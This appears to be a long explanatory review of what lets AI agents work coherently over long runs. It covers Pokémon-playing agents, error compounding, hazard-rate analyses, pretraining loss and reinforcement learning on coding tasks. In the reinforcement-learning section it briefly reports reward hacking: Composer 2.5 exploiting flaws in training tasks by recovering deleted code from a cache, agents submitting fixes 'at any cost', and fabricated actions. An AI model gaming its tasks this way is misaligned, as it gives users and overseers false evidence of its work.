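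Claude got stuck at a point where the player has to cut down a particular tree to continue. The anonymous experimenter thought Claude failed because it couldn't visually distinguish this tree from the others, and that Gemini might have got further only because it could. Bradshaw's friend later said that Gemini had instead memorized where the tree was. Neither explanation involves keeping track of a long task, so we can learn little about endurance from where Claude got stuck.

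In Gemini's run, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, even though the model accepts more than a million. Google calls this observation anecdotal, but it fits the *Vending-Bench* test in which agents with more history did worse.

### Three models in nearly the same scaffold

The anonymous experimenter tried a fairer comparison, running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 in the same scaffold. The scaffold started from a basic version that Hershey had published, and only the data format differed between models. For example, o3 often overlooked information in tool call results, so the experimenter put it in a separate message.

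Most of the features added along the way helped less than expected:

- Permanent labels for places such as doors gave a small benefit, but a wrong label could distract the model for hundreds of actions.
- Marking the squares the agent had already visited barely changed where it went. It worked better in a forest maze after the prompt told Claude to do a "depth-first search", a term from programming.
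- Maps that the models drew in text were often nonsense and probably did more harm than good.
- A critic helped on balance, although it sometimes believed the main model's mistakes and repeated them.

Without a plain text label giving the current location, the models made up a location and acted on it.

With the scaffold nearly the same, Gemini's lead over Claude mostly disappeared. Gemini's vision was slightly better, but the experimenter wasn't convinced that it played meaningfully better. o3 had some of the best and worst moments. It once got the positions of three items wrong by a few squares and searched the wrong spot for hundreds of actions. Claude was more likely to recognize when its earlier output was nonsense.

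The experimenter thinks o3 got stuck partly because it was good at remembering its context, including its own errors. Keeping facts straight and recovering from mistakes are both part of long-run coherence, but a model can improve at one without the other.

These tests were informal, and the experimenter changed the prompts along the way. Running 2,000 steps cost about $30 and was typically enough to reach the second town or make a decent attempt at the first forest. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how the three models would compare over a whole game.

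### The PokéAgent Challenge

Karten and colleagues turned the idea into a standard test and ran it as a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. One part is a race to the first gym in Pokémon Emerald, a later game. Every agent gets the screen and a little information from the game's memory, such as its team's levels and health, and has to pass the same 15 milestones. The game keeps running while the model computes its next move. An average human player takes 1 hour 22 minutes, and the fastest human speedrunner took 18.

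The paper describes each system by five features: what it reads from the game, its tools, its memory, how it gets feedback, and any extra training. Researchers can then change the scaffold or the model separately.

The scaffold made a large difference. With no scaffold, frontier models completed about 0% of the route. They wandered, repeated actions that had failed and got stuck in dialogue. Agents in the programming scaffolds Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI had path-finding and other basic game tools, but they also failed to stay coherent over thousands of decisions and often misjudged their progress. The same models succeeded in the researchers' own scaffold, which keeps a route plan, stores knowledge about the game, and has separate agents for battles, puzzles and checking whether a goal has been met.

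Changing the model also mattered. Karten and colleagues ran five models in their scaffold. Gemini 3 Flash took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. Some of this gap reflects thinking speed rather than skill, since the clock keeps running while a model thinks. Gemini 3 Flash was faster than Gemini 3 Pro but needed more actions.

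The scaffold effect is much larger here than on coding tasks, where competent scaffolds differ by only a few points. One reason is that the comparison includes runs with no scaffold, and so no memory between calls. Another is that Claude Code and Codex were compared with a scaffold that the people running the test had made for Pokémon. The result shows that a scaffold can determine whether an agent stays coherent at all, but not that better scaffolds caused the general rise in run length.

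Some of the best competition entries also relied heavily on human knowledge of the game. The fastest entry that used a language model to play took 1 hour 29 minutes and had separate prompts for seven phases of the route. Another gave the model a guidebook and pictures of the buildings it had to find, and needed only 649 steps. The two fastest entries overall used small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning on this one route. The winner finished in just over 40 minutes. Its networks were trained on what scripts did after a language model wrote them for each part of the route.

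### One stream across several models

The Claude stream is useful because the game stayed the same while the model changed. Opus 4.5 took 29,000 steps to reach an office building called Silph Co. and then spent just over 50,000 steps inside. It needed a key lying on the floor, but it treated items on the floor as worthless. A mansion with doors controlled by switches took another 112,000 steps, because the agent kept writing down wrong conclusions about the switches. In all, Opus 4.5 needed about 200,000 steps to reach Victory Road, where it couldn't find the switches it had to push boulders onto.

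Opus 4.6 got to Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, but then got stuck there for months. Opus 4.7 solved the puzzles and finished the game in May 2026.

By the time Opus 4.7 played, Hershey had removed the scaffold's critic, its hints for understanding the images and some general advice in the prompt. Hershey had also removed limits on the agent's memory files and button presses that were meant to prevent mistakes.

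But Hershey also gave Opus 4.7 new tools for zooming in on part of the screen and saving screenshots to look at later. It could also press more buttons in each step, which makes its step count hard to compare with those of older models. One commenter on the post suspected that Opus 4.7 would do worse than Opus 4.6 if measured by total button presses. Opus 4.7 may also have been lucky, because it happened to throw away the item that teaches Dig, a move that earlier models had used to leave caves before finishing the puzzles inside, losing their progress.

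Bradshaw's friend thinks better vision was the decisive improvement, since Opus 4.7 could see the switches even without zooming in. A commenter disagreed about the earlier failures, saying that Opus 4.6 could see that the switch looked different from the rest of the floor but often treated it as decoration. According to the commenter, it once wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with the next puzzles, but then deleted the note while tidying its memory. If this is right, Opus 4.6 struggled partly because it didn't keep a useful fact, and a test of long-run coherence should detect that kind of failure.

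Nobody seems to have run the older models in the newer scaffold, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the scaffold changes. The Gemini stream went in a similar direction. By about March 2026, Gemini had finished Blue without the map, the prepared path-finding and boulder agents, or the list of walkable squares, though it could still write its own path-finding programs in Python.

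In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, using only screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or information from the game's memory. Earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with more help. If the scaffold was as simple as Anthropic described, the improvement came from the model rather than from better scaffolding.

### The notes after 14,000 steps

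Anthropic has also compared the notes that two models kept while playing. After 14,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files and was still in the second town. It recorded what characters in the game said, and two of its files were near-duplicates about the same two caterpillar Pokémon. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had won three badges and had 10 files sorted into folders. One file listed lessons from the model's failures, such as which enemy to knock out before it could put the team to sleep.

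The contrast illustrates better use of a memory tool, since an agent looking for one fact will do better with 10 organized files than with 31 transcripts. But it doesn't show that the notes caused the progress, because a model that sees and fights better gets further and then has more worth writing down. Swapping the two models' files, as suggested for the BrowseComp summaries, would test whether the notes themselves make a difference.

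The notes also mixed what the model had learned during the run with what it already knew. One of Opus 4.6's entries begins "Gen 1 Bag Limit". "Gen 1" is a fan term for the first set of Pokémon games and doesn't appear in the games themselves.

### A partial replication

Anthropic published no code, step count, cost or number of attempts for the FireRed run. In July 2026, qingze tried to check the result with the roughly 800-line screenshot-and-notes scaffold described earlier. Fable 5 could press buttons or rewrite its notes, and every 20 turns the scaffold replaced the history with a summary. The game kept running while the model thought. qingze also used a Chinese fan translation, which made the text harder to read.

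Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. When the run reached its 2,000-turn limit, the agent had a team of three and was heading to the next cave. The total cost was $73.50.

The agent showed signs of coherence during the run. Early on, it walked into a ledge, learned that it could only cross ledges downhill, and wrote this down. The note remained through dozens of summaries, and the agent never tried to climb a ledge again. Later, when its strongest Pokémon was running out of attacks, it changed its plan and avoided all fights until it could reach a healing centre.

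This supports Anthropic's claim for the first of eight badges. qingze estimates that a full game would take tens of thousands of turns and cost in the low thousands of dollars if the pace stayed the same. That is a big assumption, given how long earlier models spent in two or three difficult places.

### What the model already knew

The result looked different after qingze read the model's reasoning, which suggested that Fable 5 was using prior knowledge of the game. At turn 78, it wrote a plan to go to Viridian City, collect "Oak's Parcel" from the shop and take it back to Professor Oak. It didn't receive the parcel until turn 219. It also correctly predicted which creature its rival would choose, and it used English place names from the original game although the screen showed Chinese ones.

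The model relied on what it remembered about Pokémon even though the prompt told it not to, so an instruction is not enough to keep this knowledge out. A model can hardly read the screen without prior knowledge, since even recognizing a health bar depends on having seen one before.

As a control, qingze ran Fable 5 in the same scaffold on Pokémon Crystal, which takes place in a different region. In 763 turns, including three fresh starts, the model never got past an early stretch of road, even though it understood how the ledges there worked and tested the gaps one by one. qingze concludes that the model plays well where it remembers the details and badly where it has only a rough idea of the story.

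The control is suggestive, but other differences between the games could explain the result. The road in Crystal may be harder to read from the screen. Crystal is also well known. Ashok and colleagues quizzed frontier models on how to progress through several Pokémon games and found nearly perfect scores for both Red and Crystal, but scores below 30% for Brown and Prism, two fan-made games.

Ashok and colleagues then ran one agent, based on Gemini 3.6 Flash, on known and unknown games. In Red, it chose its first creature, beat its rival and collected the parcel within 100 rounds. In Brown, it never left the starting town or obtained a creature. Similarly, it soon got its first creature in Crystal but never got one in Prism. The model and scaffold were the same each time, so the difference has to come from the games, which differ in more than how well the model knows them. In Brown, the player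 has to walk to the next town to get the first creature, which makes the opening harder.

Even in Red, whose story it knew, the agent forgot that it already had a Pokémon and kept trying to choose another when it went back to the laboratory to deliver the parcel.

Finishing Pokémon Red is weaker evidence of long-run coherence because the model already knows the game from pretraining. If a summary loses the plan, the agent can work out what to do next from the name of the town it is in. The same loss is a serious problem for an agent running a vending machine, because the plan isn't recorded anywhere else. A bad summary can't erase what the model learned in pretraining, but that knowledge of Pokémon helps only in this game and others like it.

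That can't be the whole reason newer models do better, though. Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had all learned where Professor Oak first appears, but they still often mistook his assistant for him and spent hundreds of actions trying to advance the story. Newer models may have learned more details, or they may be better at relying on what they learned when their context contains a mistake. Only the second would help on an unfamiliar task. Developers may also have trained their models on Pokémon deliberately, but there is no evidence of this.

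### Better eyesight and single runs

Vision improved at the same time as everything else. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* announcement says the model has substantially better vision than its predecessor and sees images at higher resolution. The Fable 5 announcement lists the FireRed result under vision and covers the model's focus over millions of tokens separately, using a different game as the example.

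Ashok and colleagues argue that frontier models can't play through a game like Pokémon without scaffolds that read the game's memory. Fable 5's win contradicts this, at least for a familiar game. Ashok and colleagues tested smaller models, such as GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the best completed just under half of a set of short tasks. Many failures came from misjudging positions on the screen.

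Chance is also a problem, since most of these results come from one run per model. In the PokéAgent tests, Sonnet 4.5's slowest run took more than three times as long as its fastest, even though the runs used the same scaffold and covered only the opening of the game. Over a full game, one lucky decision can save weeks. Opus 4.5 got out of Silph Co. only because, for no apparent reason, it picked up the key on a visit like many others. We don't know how many attempts Anthropic made for the FireRed run.

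The difference between 200,000 steps and 30,000 steps to Victory Road is probably too large to be luck alone, and nobody has reported a scaffold change that would explain it, so the models did improve. It is less clear what they improved at. Most of the help that newer models no longer need, such as coloured squares, location labels and path-finding, made up for weaknesses in reading the screen and navigating. The main exception is the critic, which was used to get the agent out of loops.

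The scaffolds still carry information through a run. qingze's kept summaries and notes, and Anthropic's probably did too, since the screenshots from a whole game would not fit in any current context window. Fable 5's win is therefore better evidence that models need less help with vision than that they need less help with memory.

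## Larger pretrained models and the compounding of small errors

A model that misreads the screen half as often can get much further in Pokémon, even if it is no better at planning or keeping notes. Pretraining may lengthen runs in the same way, by reducing small errors, and a short formula gives the size of the effect.

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the run. Its chance of completing two steps is *p* × *p*, and its chance of completing *t* steps is *p* multiplied by itself *t* times, or p^t. To find the run length at which the agent succeeds with probability *s*, set p^t equal to *s* and take logarithms of both sides:

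t = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's success rate on each step from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it lets the model run ten times as long, on average, before making an error. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short benchmarks can therefore make progress seem to slow down while the length of task a model can finish is still growing exponentially.

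The formula assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. If it repairs a share *r* of its mistakes, the chance of an unrepaired mistake at each step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). An agent that makes mistakes on 1% of its steps and repairs 90% of those mistakes lasts about 693 steps, as long as one that makes mistakes on 0.1% of its steps and repairs none. We therefore can't tell from run length alone whether pretraining made mistakes rarer or reinforcement learning taught the agent to recover from them.

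Recovering from mistakes must matter in practice. A year of *Vending-Bench 2* takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. If any mistake were fatal, an agent would have to get about 99.98% of its messages right to have an even chance of finishing. Agents now finish the year with thousands of dollars, more likely because most of their mistakes are harmless or repaired than because they make almost none.

### Long runs of a very simple task

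Sinha and colleagues tested whether larger models last longer when the task requires no planning and no outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Since the model was given both the plan and the knowledge it needed, it could fail only at carrying out the plan.

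The models came from two open families, Qwen3 with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and Gemma3 with 4 to 27 billion. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn, but the larger ones kept the total correct for many more turns. The benefit of size showed no sign of tapering off, but each family had at most four sizes, too few to fit a reliable trend.

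Even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would not have done so until turn 69, so its per-turn accuracy must have dropped. Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it already had. This score fell too, so the decline isn't just the result of one early mistake spoiling every later total.

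The input gets longer with every turn, and it also contains more of the model's own mistakes. One experiment separated the effects of length and errors by rewriting the history. With all the earlier answers correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, but it improved with model size and was nearly perfect above 200 billion parameters. With wrong answers inserted, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, even for the very large models.

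Larger models therefore overcame the problems caused by longer input, at least up to 100 turns, but not those caused by earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call the effect of earlier mistakes "self-conditioning". They argue that it happens because pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a series of wrong answers is another wrong answer.

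Qwen3 models that reason before answering, which their developer trained with reinforcement learning, didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The training may have made them aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation, or they may have ignored the earlier answers, since their reasoning never referred to them. Deleting the earlier turns, a scaffold change that needs no training, also helped the ordinary models. Telling models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

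An agent on a real task can't always ignore its own history. An agent running a vending machine, for example, needs to know what it ordered last week, including any mistaken orders. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including a simulated shop. The Pokémon runs give some reason to doubt that reasoning eliminates this effect, since o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both reasoning models, still seemed to get stuck on their own past errors and actions.

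### Whether agents have a half-life

The compounding formula also works when task length is measured in human time instead of steps. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate would then halve each time the task grows by a fixed amount, called the half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

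On this account, the 180-fold rise in time horizon from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.6 would mean that the risk of failure per minute fell by the same factor. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that a long task is a chain of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

If this account is right, the 80% horizon should also be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. GPT-5 fits less well. Its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR's figure was 25 minutes.

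Later analyses added a second parameter. They fitted a Weibull curve, in which the chance of surviving a task of length *t* is

S(t) = exp(−(t/c)^κ),

where *c* sets the time scale and κ sets how the risk changes. If κ is 1, the risk is constant, and if κ is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. GPT-5's two horizons imply a κ of roughly 0.67. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), an analysis by Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord then gave up the half-life and concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

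We would expect the risk of failure to fall during a task if agents recover from mistakes, or if an agent that gets through the first hour has understood the problem. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve, even if the risk is constant within every task. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of work on half of its tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks. On two-hour tasks, it completes 81% of the easy ones and 1% of the hard ones. That is 41% overall, compared with the 25% expected from a half-life of one hour, so the risk appears to fall.

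Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper. *Within-task hazards* goes further and argues that success rates across many tasks can't separate a change in risk during a task from differences between tasks. METR's data suggest that the differences between tasks are large, since on most tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 got the same result in every attempt. The declining curve is therefore not good evidence that agents recover.

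An agent's risk of failure per minute of human task time also varies. Fithian found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. If the risk per minute were constant, an agent that completes 90% of the 2-minute tasks would complete only about 21% of the 30-minute ones.

Risk falls in METR's data, while the models Sinha and colleagues tested got worse with every turn. Both results can be right, because a model doing the addition task gets no sign that its total is wrong, while a programming agent can run its code and see an error message. To find out how risk changes during a run, researchers would need to record when agents go wrong as well as whether they finish.

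### Telling pretraining apart from later training

Comparing small and large versions of one open model is a fairly clean test of scale, but the leading laboratories don't publish such versions. OpenAI released a different kind of evidence in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted to give developers a shared measure for deciding how fast to proceed.

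Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text it hasn't seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to each actual token, averaged over the test text, so a lower loss is better.

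Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the loss describes the model before reinforcement learning. If two models have the same loss, a difference in what they can do probably comes from later training or the scaffold.

According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a short summary on overfeed.news, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are averages per token, the typical probability the model gave to the token that actually came next rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. We can't put these probabilities into the compounding formula, because several tokens may be equally good at a given point, and an agent that writes a different but correct line of code has not made a mistake.

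GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is the closest test of more pretraining without reasoning training in a leading model. OpenAI (2025) called it the company's largest model so far, with more pretraining than GPT-4o. Its later training was similar to GPT-4o's, relying on example answers and human feedback along with some new techniques. The natural comparison is with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released a few months earlier. But METR's pre-release test of GPT-4.5 is a poor basis for ranking the two on long tasks, because METR had an earlier checkpoint and received it only a week before the release.

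A better comparison is between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, which have about the same loss, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI thus had a base model of that quality a year earlier, so anything GPT-5.5 does better comes mostly from something other than a lower loss. METR has not published a time horizon for GPT-5.5, so this comparison doesn't show how much longer it can work than GPT-4.5.

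Similarly, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Lorica credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

Mowshowitz also points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. In that period, the time horizon METR measured for OpenAI's models grew to more than two hours. Better pretraining, at least as measured by this loss, can't explain much of that rise.

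It may explain more elsewhere. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%) happened without an improvement in loss.

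That leaves up to half for pretraining, a larger share than OpenAI's flat years suggest. However, the estimate is for a general index, not for long runs. Release date is also a proxy for everything else that changed over the period, so the 52% includes better reinforcement learning and any other improvement after pretraining.

Loss can also fall without a larger model. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published recipes and public data of different years. From 2019 to 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the same is true of large models, some of the gains that people attribute to size come from cleaner and better-chosen text.

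### The sharp fall in loss in 2026

After the flat years, OpenAI's loss began to drop quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 published models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other fits give a speedup of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

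Time horizons have also been growing faster. They doubled about every seven months when METR introduced the measure, and about every 3.6 months on the chart it updated in November 2026. Better pretraining may have caused the recent growth, since a small drop in the error rate can greatly lengthen a run, but the faster growth alone doesn't establish the cause.

The match in timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because laboratories were also expanding reinforcement learning and improving their scaffolds in 2026, which fits the timing just as well. An earlier speed-up did not come from a break in loss. Epoch AI finds that METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat and reasoning models were arriving.

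Progress on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test, did not speed up along with the other measures. Models taking the test get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on this kind of set-up. If better pretraining had driven the speed-up on the other measures, we would expect to see it on WeirdML V2 too.

The general indices give little support for a second speed-up in 2026. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's capability index nor METR's own shows a break matching the one in the loss. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and that improving this ability can raise scores while the loss stays about the same. Similarly, Kaplan says large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved Anthropic's models but barely changed their loss.

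The break may also reflect changes at OpenAI more than changes in AI in general. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. This is informed guesswork, but it fits the flat stretch before the break. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had never flattened out as OpenAI's did.

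The timing of Anthropic's progress fits poorly with a pretraining explanation based on OpenAI's curve. METR's time horizon had already more than doubled from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 by February 2026, the month of the break in OpenAI's curve. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that each company's rate of progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. He suspects that each company sped up when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which would mean Anthropic adopted it later.

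The loss figures are also open to some doubt. OpenAI measured them on a small amount of its own code, and newer models may have seen more code in training. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Ivanov's results are mildly reassuring, because they hardly changed when he measured loss on web text instead of code.

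OpenAI could directly test whether lower pretraining loss helps agents run longer by giving the same reinforcement learning to a base model from before the break and one from after it, then running both on long tasks in the same scaffold. If the newer model lasted much longer, the improvement would be due to its lower loss, or at least to the pretraining that produced it.

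## Reinforcement learning on long agentic tasks

Several companies have published scores for an open model before and after they trained it further, so outsiders can see fairly directly what agentic reinforcement learning adds.

### One round of training

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process of training Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model. Each task is a real bug report from GitHub. The model works in a sandbox containing a copy of the program, where it can run commands, search and edit files, and submit its work. Tests then check the result.

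The model makes ten complete attempts, or rollouts, at each task. A rollout earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, with a deduction for running past a set number of steps. The training program then compares each rollout with the others on the same task:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Suppose two of the ten rollouts succeed and none runs too long. The average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each success has an advantage of 2 and each failure has an advantage of −0.5. The update adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens the model wrote in the successful rollouts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. The updated model then produces the next rollouts. Golubev and colleagues repeated this cycle more than 100 times.

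If all ten rollouts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that solves a task 1% of the time will fail all ten attempts about 90% of the time, so it learns very little from the hardest tasks.

### Why long tasks are hard to learn from

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If an agent spends 20 steps editing the wrong file and then fixes the bug, the update makes those 20 steps more likely too. Working out which steps deserve the reward is called credit assignment. *TRACE* (2026) explains that the final reward does not show which turns made a correct answer more or less likely.

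Averaging over many rollouts helps, because useless steps turn up in failures as well as successes, but it can take a lot of rollouts. If a habit raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, it takes about 200 rollouts with the habit and 200 without it to distinguish the effect from chance. If the habit raises the chance only to 51%, it takes about 20,000 of each. On a long task, most single decisions probably have effects closer to one percentage point than ten, and each rollout takes more compute.

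Researchers have several remedies:

- Partial rewards give the agent credit for progress, such as passing some of the tests or reducing the number of compiler errors.
- A second model can estimate the value of each step or judge it directly. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a travel-planning system that combines such step-by-step judgments with the final result.
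- Several rollouts can start from the same midpoint. They share everything up to that point, so any difference in their results must come from later decisions or from chance.
- A hint can correct one faulty step.

The coding company Cursor used hints to train its model Composer 2.5. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of an agent that calls a nonexistent tool, gets an error message and carries on. One such error among hundreds of tool calls hardly affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a reminder of the available tools just before the mistake, which makes the model more likely to choose a valid one. It then trains the model, on that turn only, to choose the same way without the reminder.

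These remedies have not solved the problem. In November 2026, *ProCAP* still described credit assignment over long runs as a bottleneck that different training systems share.

### Habits that could lengthen a run

Reinforcement learning strengthens a habit that helps on many tasks more easily than a single good decision, because the habit recurs in thousands of rollouts. An agent will succeed more often if it runs the tests before submitting, tries again after an error, or carries on until the job is finished.

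Developers can also train for these habits directly. *FC-SWE* (2026) trains agents to recover after a check on their proposed fix. Cursor penalized Composer 2 during training for writing to-do items and leaving them unfinished.

Training can also teach bad habits. Many developers discard rollouts that exceed the context limit, but Golubev and colleagues found that in these rollouts the agent was often stuck in a loop. If those rollouts are discarded, training never penalizes looping, so the agent may loop more often. The researchers also warn that rewarding only success encourages agents to submit a fix "at any cost", even when it is unlikely to work. Composer 2.5 learned to exploit flaws in some of its training tasks. When asked to rebuild a deleted feature, it once recovered part of the missing code from a leftover cache file. Fabricated actions, another possible side effect of training,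 are covered in a separate section below.

An agent can improve while taking fewer steps. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that at medium effort the company's SWE-2 coding model scored higher than its predecessor, SWE-1.7, and took 53 steps per task, compared with 127. Cognition had penalized cost during training, but it had also moved to a stronger starting model, so training may not explain all of the improvement.

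### What training added to Composer 2

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, in two stages. The first stage is continued pretraining, in which the model learns to predict more text, mostly code. Cursor used most of the computing power in this stage on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then extended them to 256,000 and finished with a short round of training on example coding tasks. The second stage is reinforcement learning on coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions, with more of the harder tasks as training went on. Cursor also trained the model to summarize its own history, which the next section covers.

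| | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's scaffold | 36.0% | 65.1% | 47.3% |
| Kimi K2.5, developer's own figures | | 73.0% | 50.8% |
| Composer 2 in Cursor's scaffold | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |

CursorBench is Cursor's own benchmark, built from its engineers' coding sessions. The median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the two SWE-bench versions that Cursor examined. The 25-point gain on CursorBench is large, but Cursor gives no score for the model after continued pretraining alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

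Cursor used a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, to test how continued pretraining affects later reinforcement learning. It gave three copies different amounts of continued pretraining, then the same brief fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The copies with lower loss earned higher rewards after the same number of training steps. This is a small version of the experiment needed to show whether OpenAI's falling loss helps its agents run longer, but it has only three data points and measures reward rather than length of run. The copies with lower loss may also have started reinforcement learning ahead and gained no more from it than the others.

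Cursor followed the same thinking when it chose a starting model. It compared candidates on their coding knowledge, their loss on its private code and their ability to track a file through many edits. It ignored their scores as agents because reinforcement learning can change those drastically. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 over DeepSeek V3.2, which had a lower loss, because Kimi had more coding knowledge and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

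### Other models with a known starting point

Golubev and colleagues give scores for every stage. The SWE-rebench columns cover newer tasks that they kept out of training.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, one attempt | SWE-bench Verified, best of ten | SWE-rebench, May | SWE-rebench, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 11.4% | 31.0% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| Fine-tuned on its own successes | 20.5% | 43.0% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
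| First stage of reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 54.6% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| Second stage, with longer runs | 39.0% | 58.4% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

The original model's main problem was badly formatted commands, so some of the early gain came from learning to use the tools at all. The first stage of reinforcement learning added 15 points on SWE-bench Verified. The second stage doubled the context window and the maximum number of turns, and the agent began taking more steps and submitting its work more often.

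This second stage is the closest thing here to a test of training on longer runs, and it added little. The score rose by 3.3 points on SWE-bench Verified, but the differences on the newer tasks were small and within the margin of error. The final model was also tested with twice the context window of the previous one, which could explain part of the 3.3-point gain.

*SWE-Universe* (2026) allowed up to 200 turns per rollout. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on SWE-bench Multilingual from about 32% to 42%, but the 42% is its peak during training, so it slightly overstates the result.

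Comparing two of Cognition's models is useful because the second started from a better model. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) started from Kimi K2.7 Code, and SWE-2 started from the larger Kimi K3. The scores are from FrontierCode 1.1 Main, Cognition's own benchmark.

| Starting model | Before Cognition's training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 30.1% | 42.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 50.0% |

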